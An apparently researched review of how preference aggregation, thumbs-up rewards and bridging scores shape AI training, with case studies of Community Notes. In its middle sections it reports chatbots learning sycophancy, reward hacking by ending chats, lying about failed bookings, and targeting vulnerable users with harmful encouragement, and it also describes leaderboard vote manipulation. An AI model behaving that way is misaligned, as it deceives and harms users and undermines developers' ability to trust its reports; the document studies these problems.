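If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, both standard training and Nash learning give the first answer every time. A shift of two points would reverse the result completely. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the model to give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. They set four requirements, or axioms:

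- **Monotonicity:** moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes the model give it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favors it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the rate at which the model gives a group's favorite answer, divided by the group's share, never falls below a set level.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a limit, which depends on the group's share, on how often a group can get its favorite answer by misreporting its preferences.

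Picking a random person and giving their favorite answer would meet all four. But pairwise choices don't show exactly how many people rank each answer first, so Kim and colleagues use an upper limit, which is the share of people who chose the answer in its worst matchup. For X, Y and Z, those limits are 60%, 40% and 10%. They add up to 110%, so the method scales them down and gives X 55% of the time, Y 36% and Z 9%. The true shares of people who rank each answer first are 60%, 30% and 10%.

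A group with share w can never push its favorite above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. This bound is weak, since it would let a 10% group reach 55%, but the actual limit is often much tighter. In the example, the ten people who like Z best could raise Z from 9.1% to 10% by claiming to prefer X to Y, but no higher. In a test by Kim and colleagues on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group that misreported gained 6.1 percentage points on average under standard training, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under one version of their method. However, the fully proportional version beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard training.

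The limit applies only to lying about preferences. A group could still benefit from brigading, because creating more accounts increases w. The bridging midpoint, by contrast, doesn't depend on group sizes.

### What a small or extreme group gets

These aims lead to different answers for the same 100 raters. For bridging, suppose people approve of anything worth at least 3 to them, and the two sides are the 60 who love X and the 40 who don't.

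| Aim | Answer given |
|---|---|
| Highest average value | X |
| Standard training on pooled choices | Y |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Z |
| Proportional weight | X 55%, Y 36%, Z 9% |
| Bridging between the two sides | Y |

Max-min picks Z because of ten people. Compared with Y, Z makes each of them better off by 1 and each of the other 90 worse off by 1. The main objection to max-min is that it gives the least satisfied group something close to a veto, however small the group or extreme its views. It also rewards a group for seeming hard to please. Bradley-Terry scores show only differences within a group, so someone has to decide where each group's scale starts before anyone can say which group is worst off.

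One reply is that MaxMin-RLHF uses a group's average reward over all prompts, so a group can lose on one question and still do well overall, and it has no veto over any particular answer. This reply doesn't work for max-min agreement, which scores answers one at a time. If the ten were a third group in the example, all three answers would score zero, because each has a group in which nobody approves of it.

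A second reply is to keep the veto but make a group's veto power proportional to its size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind, called the proportional veto core. It lets 30% of people block an answer if they all rank it below more than 70% of the alternatives, while a group of 10% would need to rank it below more than 90%. In the example, the ten can't block anything alone, but they can block X together with the 30 others who get nothing from it. The 60 can block Z, so only Y remains.

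The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that any rule that gives groups more blocking power than this will sometimes leave no option at all, as Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* They also found that the plain rule can reject options that almost everyone approves of and keep one that nobody approves of. In their version, people can help block only what they disapprove of, and an option becomes harder to block as its support grows.

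A group's power to block answers also depends on the pool of alternatives, so whoever chooses the pool also decides how much protection small groups get. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Because the insults are such a small share of the model's output, even a very small minority can block them. If the model wrote insults half the time, the same minority could not block them.

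Bridging gives a small group less power and less protection. Suppose 2% of raters want an answer that everyone else finds abhorrent. With proportional weighting, the model would give that answer about 2% of the time, while with bridging those raters would be a small part of one side and their answer would score close to zero. But bridging might help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example no more than pooling does. If they are spread evenly across the political divide, each side's approval rate mostly reflects its better-off members. Chooi and colleagues similarly criticize bridging on platforms like Polis for protecting only the groups that the software has already identified, while a proportional veto covers any set of people who agree on what they object to.

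## Incidents and experiments with engagement and thumbs-up training

Proofs about pooled preferences take people's wishes as given and show how well a formula combines them. Thumbs-up training adds another difficulty because the person who rates an answer is usually the person who asked the question, so a model can get a thumbs-up by telling them what they want to hear.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger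 pangs, and it wrote them.

OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A more specific account followed on May 2. When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

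The incident is only suggestive evidence about the effect of thumbs-up votes. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account compares the same update with and without the votes.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and users seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks specifically tested for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. The A/B test was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured thumbs votes, side-by-side choices and usage. A model trained partly to win thumbs-up votes should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved.

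By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, it had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, offer more personalization and explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior. That last idea could include bridging, but OpenAI didn't say how it would count the feedback.

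*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all. OpenAI still considers the votes useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since it may mean the answer was right or only that it was pleasant to read.

### Love reactions as a reward

A Meta experiment isolates the effect of user reactions much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight given to "love" reactions. Love reactions are heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message, and only about one message in 1,000 gets one. The team preferred them to thumbs-up votes partly because they better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second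 week.

Han and colleagues first trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict the chance of a love reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions Meta saw among real users. They then added this reward to two others, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and ran a live A/B test of the results with at least a million prompts per version.

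| Weight on love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the 28% gain, about 128 messages in 100,000 got a heart, up from 100. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% range from under 1% to about 19%. The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

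The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the language model exploited it. This is reward hacking, or raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

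The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Both faults would matter on disputed topics. A reward model can therefore predict approval accurately and still provide a poor reward, and the same could be true of one that predicts bridging scores. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding love reactions only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. That might stop the needless goodbyes, but it would depend on the accuracy of the helpfulness score.

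### Learning which users to target

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot on vulnerable people to see how badly it will treat them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, therefore used language models to play the users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones and started the next round. They built four settings:

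- **Therapy talk:** users describe a temptation, such as drug use, and reward the chatbot for supporting it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and they give better ratings later if they try it and enjoy it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
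- **Politics:** users reveal their opinions in the way they ask a question. The chatbot agreed often from the start and learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average behavior would probably miss this.

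Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, and neither solved the problem. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They next used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a list of written principles and one that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best across the settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change after the harmful training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they did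 not differ from the original model's.

These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many such people there are.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. In some of them, Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution or wrote every message in a romantic dispute. The severe forms occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got thumbs-up votes at an above-average rate. This is only a correlation, and people who leave ratings may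 not be typical. Still, a reward based on those votes would favor responses with more potential for distortion.

### What Twitter's engagement ranking amplified

Clicks and viewing time can favor a political camp more directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users in the United States, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from users' choices about whom to follow. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which set each came from.

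The ranking favored tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by a fairly small 0.24 standard deviations. The difference in anger was much larger, at 0.75 standard deviations among political tweets. After reading the tweets the ranking chose, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they liked the ranking's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political content people said they wanted.

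One remedy is to ask people what they want and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets that each person rated highest out of about 20. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But people's answers still favored their own side. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing the other side's tweets, and attacks on the reader's own side became rarer while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The team had more success with a small change, breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

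The audit's simulated feed could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so it may have had few polite tweets from the other side to show. The audit also measured only immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on affective polarization. Neither study involved training a language model.

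### Flattery and partisanship

Raw feedback can therefore make a system flatter its users, telling people with opposite views that they are each right, or make it partisan, favoring one camp no matter who is asking. Twitter's ranking did some of both, because it chose posts for each reader, and the posts that held a reader's attention were often attacks on the other camp.

A chatbot can adapt to each person more closely than a feed can, because it writes them a new answer. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with personas that held different political views, and found that the chatbots adapted political content to the user's side. They report that the effect appeared quickly and was strongest for extreme personas. The chatbots sometimes encouraged people to act on their views in the real world.

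Bridging responds very differently to partisanship and flattery. Suppose the 70 L raters and 30 R raters from the earlier example each ask a chatbot about the same disputed policy. A partisan chatbot gives everyone answer A, side L's favorite. A flattering chatbot gives each user the answer their own side likes, and everyone approves.

If each person rates only their own conversation, the partisan chatbot scores as answer A did, with 73% approval overall but a max-min score of only 10%, so bridging catches the fault. The flattering chatbot gets 100% approval from both sides, so it scores perfectly under max-min agreement, the product and the midpoint. Bridging can't penalize it because no one has seen what it told the other side.

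*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. The model told both people that they were not in the wrong in 25% of the conflicts without special instructions, and in 63% when instructed to be very agreeable.

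Users may not notice the flattery, either. In three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them. They also saw those chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. If a chatbot told L and R users opposite things to agree with each, both groups might well say it was neutral when its developer asked.

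#### How much people like flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied 1,604 people across two experiments. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed it. Those who got the supportive chatbot rated its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. None of the traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, such as age and personality, significantly changed the preference. This suggests that flattery appeals to people of all parties, although party is not among the traits they list.

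The comparison was rather extreme, because the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may simply dislike being scolded. Naveed and Fain avoided this problem by comparing flattering versions of their model with its ordinary version and with one told to put accuracy first while staying respectful. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one. But the 200 people who discussed policy with these chatbots rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.

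However, the flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people objected to the disagreement itself or to the chatbot's tone.

### Who rates the answer

A developer could counter political flattery by showing the same answer to people on both sides, as Community Notes does when its contributors all judge the same text. If R raters see what the chatbot told an L user, many will mark it down, and its bridging score will fall. Separating the rater from the user also helps because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses.

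Flattery about private matters is harder for bridging to filter out. If a chatbot tells someone that their business plan is brilliant, raters on the left and right have no political reason to disagree, and if both groups like the warm tone, the answer gets a high score. Any protection has to come from the fact that the raters aren't the ones being flattered, not from the formula that combines their votes.

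Distance from a conflict does seem to help people judge it. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of the posts. Raters can lose that distance, though. In their other experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to imagine they had written such a post, and these participants also rated the flattering answer 9% higher.

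*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of human choices that developers can use for training. The measure for each set was the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
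|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Workers told to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The last column covers claims about morality or relationships that deserved correction. Chatbot Arena users strongly favored agreement there, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred pushback. That is encouraging for using a varied group of raters. But the raters may not explain the whole difference, because the datasets also contain different questions and answers, and in about 70% of the Community Alignment pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. The study also pooled the choices in each dataset without applying a bridging formula, so if the raters do explain the result, it is because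 of who they were and what the task asked of them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. But they did not train models on these choices, and training can enlarge a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user, but 50% of its top-scoring answers do. Training that favors those top-scoring answers will then increase flattery, even if raters show little preference for it on average. A small average gap like the one in Community Alignment is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that training would make a model more sycophantic.

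Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading guides for 20 values, and its guide for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validate the user's views. They then trained a small Llama model on each guide and on one rewarding the opposite value. In all 20 pairs, training on the original guide led to more unwarranted agreement, by about three percentage points on average. The team had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

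Some flattery also arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user just before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Chatbots with memory can use such profiles in ordinary conversations. If raters only judged answers written without a profile, even a perfect bridging reward would not account for this effect, so the training conversations would need to include profiles.

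## What changed when Community Notes replaced majority voting

Community Notes first scored notes by their share of "helpful" votes and later by bridging, which measures cross-partisan agreement, and some contributors rated notes under both methods. Researchers can therefore compare a large system before and after the switch. The switch changed which notes the public saw, but nobody trained a language model on either score.

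*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, by Anna Bertani, Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri, describes the rule Twitter used until February 28, 2022, when the system was still called Birdwatch. A note with at least five ratings was labeled helpful if at least 84% of them were positive, and not helpful if at most 29% were. If a note had only five or six ratings, one "not helpful" vote could keep it from being labeled helpful.

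The rule required a high share of raters to approve, regardless of who they were. In the earlier example, all of side L and 10% of side R approved of Answer A. That came to 73% overall, so it would have failed. It would have passed if L had made up 83% of the raters instead of 70%. Answer B, approved by about two thirds of each side, would have failed with any mix of raters.

### How contributors rated the other party's notes

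Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied Birdwatch contributors during the pilot. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) gives their figures for how often contributors rated a note helpful:

| | Notes by Democrats | Notes by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic raters | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republican raters | 25.9% | 87.1% |

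At these rates, an average note by a Republican would reach 84% only if about 93% of its raters were Republicans, and an average note by a Democrat would fall just short of 84% even if all its raters were Democrats.

Party loyalty may not explain the whole gap. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. So a Republican who read a Democrat's note was often reading criticism of a fellow Republican. The notes may also have differed in quality.

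Contributors could have partisan motives and still be right about the tweets they flagged. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. Rand argued that the system could work well if each party mostly flagged the other's false claims. But under a vote count, people also have to approve of fair criticism of their own side, and the ratings suggest that they often didn't.

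### What readers thought of the selected notes

Twitter's team tested bridging on ordinary users before adopting it. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors, using 38 notes. They randomly assigned people to see tweets alone, to see tweets with notes, or to say how helpful the notes were. This is the share in each party who found the notes at least somewhat helpful:

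| Readers | Notes chosen by the 84% rule | Notes chosen by bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% (±3) | 75% (±6) |
| Independents | 41% (±5) | 51% (±9) |
| Republicans | 35% (±6) | 47% (±12) |

The share of people who found the notes helpful rose most among Republicans, who liked the notes least, and did not fall among Democrats. This is the pattern one would hope for from bridging, but the margins of error overlap in every row, and fewer than half of Republicans found even the bridging notes helpful.

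Notes chosen by bridging also seemed to correct more mistakes. People who saw them were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of bridging. About 89% of the responses in the main analysis of belief concerned notes that had passed the 84% rule, so that rule had filtered out very little. Only about 24% concerned notes that bridging had picked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting fewer notes rather than from requiring agreement across parties, and a stricter vote threshold might have achieved it too. The team had also used the December survey to decide which algorithm to adopt, which tends to make the chosen algorithm look better than it is.

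A second survey, in April 2022, tested 46 notes chosen by bridging alone. 78% of Democrats, 53% of independents and 48% of Republicans found them helpful, and the notes reduced agreement with the tweets by 26%. The effect on agreement did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Some notes had scored as low as 0.3, below the 0.40 needed for publication, which may help explain the drop from 41% to 26%. The survey included no notes chosen by the old rule, so it couldn't confirm that bridging did better. The team removed three notes with factual errors before each survey for ethical reasons.

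Between July and September 2022, Twitter ran a live test in which some users saw published notes and others didn't. People who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts they were attached to. This is good evidence for showing notes, but not for choosing one scoring rule over another, because every note in the test had passed the same rule.

### Contributors before and after the switch

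Bertani and colleagues asked whether the contributors themselves changed. They fitted the Community Notes model separately to English-language ratings from July 2021 to February 2022 and from March to September 2022. The usual filters left 4,139 notes and 2,196 raters in the first period and 4,666 notes and 2,171 raters in the second. The study's reported total of 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors counts anyone active in both periods twice.

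In the first period, the rater factors formed two peaks, one for each side of the main disagreement. The peaks were less distinct in the second period. The change was moderate, with the share of raters below any given point on the scale moving by at most 13 percentage points. The positions of the notes changed by a similar amount. The two-peaked pattern weakened gradually from March 2022 but was still present among raters at the end. Average leniency and average note intercepts did not change significantly.

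The study also examined whom people approved of, without using the model. Bertani and colleagues drew a network that linked each rater to the authors whose notes they clearly liked or disliked. They then looked for the split into two camps that left the fewest links out of place, meaning likes between camps or dislikes within one. They compared that number with the result for the same network after shuffling the likes and dislikes at random:

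alignment = 1 − (misplaced links in the real network / average number in the shuffled networks)

An alignment of 1 would mean two perfectly separate camps.

| | Before | After | After, only people also present before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.740 | 0.649 | 0.620 |
| Share of links that were negative | 0.320 | 0.390 | 0.446 |

The real network had 26% as many misplaced links as the shuffled ones before the switch and 35% afterwards, so contributors' dislikes followed the line between the two camps less closely. Contributors also disliked each other's notes more often. Both changes were larger among people who had contributed throughout, so newcomers alone can't explain them.

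Bertani and colleagues suggest one reason for the extra negativity. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status, and spotting a flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support it. That could be right, but they cite the 2026 version of X's guide, and contributors may have faced different rules in 2022.

#### Did the notes get better?

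Bertani and colleagues picked 80 notes at random from each period and had ten people recruited online judge each note. A note's score was the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who didn't. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, meaning the share of "helpful" judgments rose from about 58% to 64%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), so it isn't firm evidence of an improvement, though a test with only 80 notes per period could easily have missed a real one.

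Another problem is that Bertani and colleagues wanted to know whether the new algorithm selected better notes, but they sampled notes regardless of whether either rule had approved them. Their test therefore compares what contributors wrote in the two periods, including the many notes that no reader outside the program would have seen. A test of selection would have to compare the notes that each rule chose.

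#### Why the study can't prove cause

The timing is consistent with an effect of bridging. Rater positions began to converge in the month after the switch. Contributors also knew they had a reason to think differently about their ratings, because a banner in the rating interface told them that majority rule no longer decided a note's status.

But other things changed too. Twitter announced the new scoring on March 3, 2022, as part of an expansion of Birdwatch. The number of people submitting ratings roughly doubled, from 6,155 in the first period to 12,813 in the second, while the number left after the filters barely changed. The filters kept 36% of raters before the switch and only 17% after it, and one of the filters removes people who often disagree with the consensus. The news also changed, because Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch. If people divide differently over a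 war than over vaccines or elections, their ratings could become less two-sided under any scoring rule.

Comparing the same contributors across both periods controls for turnover, but those contributors still saw different posts in each. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causality. Twitter could have established it by randomly assigning some contributors to the old rule and comparing the groups over the same months. The rater factor also doesn't measure ideology directly, so even a proven effect on ratings wouldn't show that anyone's politics had moderated.

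### Fewer notes, and later ones

When Bertani and colleagues applied both rules to the same months of data, bridging labeled a smaller share of notes than the 84% rule did, although bridging's share grew after the switch.

The shortfall remained after the program had grown much larger. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, analyzed the 1.6 million notes written by January 2025. Only 8.3% had reached helpful status, and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Of the posts with a proposed note, only 13.55% ever had one reach helpful status.

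Some notes also disappear after readers have seen them. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X displayed 10.0% of the notes in a dataset from November 2022 to July 2024 and later stopped displaying 30.2% of those, so only about 7% of all the notes stayed up. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024, and raised the concern that note writers may give up if most of their notes never appear.

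The notes that do appear are often late. Mohammadi and colleagues put the average delay at 26 hours, while half of a post's reposts come within about six. Averages overstate the typical delay, though. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), helpful notes took an average of 21.7 hours to reach that status after they were written, but the median was 6.2 hours. Part of the delay also comes before a note is written. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict.

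It is hard to say how much of the missing coverage comes from bridging itself. Many notes get too few ratings, which would be a problem for any careful rule. X also gives up some coverage on purpose through its separate test for one-sided support. Disagreement reduces coverage too. The most annotated post in Mohammadi and colleagues' data was Donald Trump's mugshot, posted in August 2023 with a caption about election interference. Contributors wrote 90 notes on it, and none reached helpful status. The same review cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that accurate notes are less likely to be rated helpful on more polarizing subjects.

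### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposed a way to publish more notes while still requiring support from both sides. X's main model holds back notes with few ratings. Under the proposed rule, the decision would depend on whether X has already published other notes on weaker evidence.

It describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the rater scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far out on that side. Support and opposition are measured against each rater's usual generosity, with a cap so that no single rating counts for too much. The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions:

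1. Its evidence is at least as strong on all eight numbers as that of five notes X has already published.
2. No note that X has rated not helpful has evidence at least as strong on all eight.
3. Its total support is at least that of about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass after one more rating, as negative as the cap allows, from either side.

A precedent can be about a different subject from the note being judged, because the rule compares only their ratings. If the raters' estimated traits and the list of precedents stay fixed, an extra supportive rating can never make a note lose its approval, although this can happen under X's formula.

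Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The new rule approved 69,074 of those but not the other 22,596, and it also approved 35,945 notes that X had not published. Publishing every note approved by either rule would raise the share of notes published from 10.7% to 14.9%. When both rules approved a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

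Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people who had been shown notes at random by X. They rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as the notes that only X's system published (86.5%) but less than all the notes X published (90.8%). About a third of the additional notes that the rule approved before their status would have locked no longer qualified at the time of locking. If the rule waited until then, it would add only 22,351 notes, but random raters found these as helpful as X's own. Because the ratings are pooled, they don't show whether each side found the additional notes equally helpful.

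A simpler change might work as well as the precedent rule. When Laprevotte loosened a rebuilt version of X's newer second model, the notes added only by this version scored about two percentage points higher than those added only by the precedent rule. However, lowering the threshold in X's main model let in worse notes than the precedent rule did.

In simulations, adding the precedent rule on top of X's system also cut the share of targeted notes that an attacker with one established account could suppress, from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it raised the share that an attacker with five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%. The test replayed old ratings, so it couldn't show how raters would respond to seeing more notes in public.

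### The cost of ratings for training

The shortage of published notes matters less for training a language model, because a reward model can also learn from the ratings on notes that X never publishes. RLCF, the proposal to train on predicted bridging scores, needs varied ratings more than a large stock of published notes. Delay also matters less, since developers can finish collecting ratings before they train, but the reward model would still have little data on events of the past few days.

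Ratings cost money when volunteers don't supply them. The dataset in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* contains about 35 million ratings and 43,782 notes that were ever displayed, or about 800 ratings per displayed note. At ten cents per rating, a developer would pay about $80 per displayed note, compared with ten cents for a single pairwise choice at the same price.

A developer could greatly reduce the cost by assigning raters instead of waiting for them to turn up. Ten paid raters from each side would cost $2 per answer at that price, and every answer would get ratings from both sides. The developer would first have to learn which side each rater is on, either by asking or by collecting enough ratings from them beforehand. The original Community Notes model excluded anyone with fewer than ten ratings.

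Bertani and colleagues suspect that contributors adapted to bridging. If they did, paid raters might too, since people may rate differently when they know that only cross-party agreement counts than when they think they are casting an ordinary vote. Old ratings collected for another purpose could then be a poor guide to how people would rate under a bridging reward.

More money can't create agreement where there is none, so a reward model trained mainly on published notes would have few examples from the most divisive subjects, where cross-partisan agreement would be most valuable. Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that, in an extreme case, the system might identify good notes only on trivial topics, although in practice they had seen it find good ones on contentious political and health questions.

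## How well agreement scores resist coordinated voting

Researchers have tested coordinated voting mostly by adding simulated votes to copies of real data. Their attacks on bridging all concern Community Notes, and none involves a language model trained on bridging scores. Laprevotte points out that nobody has formally worked out what bridging guarantees, so for now researchers can only measure its resistance to coordinated voting by experiment.

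### What raw votes allow

Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores. To promote a model, an attacker has to recognize its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified models with more than 95% accuracy, then simulated attacks using about 1.7 million recorded votes. Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes. The attacker also had to submit tens of thousands of prompts, because any one model appears in few comparisons. Without protections, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all for learning to recognize the models. The site has always had some protections, and its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings.

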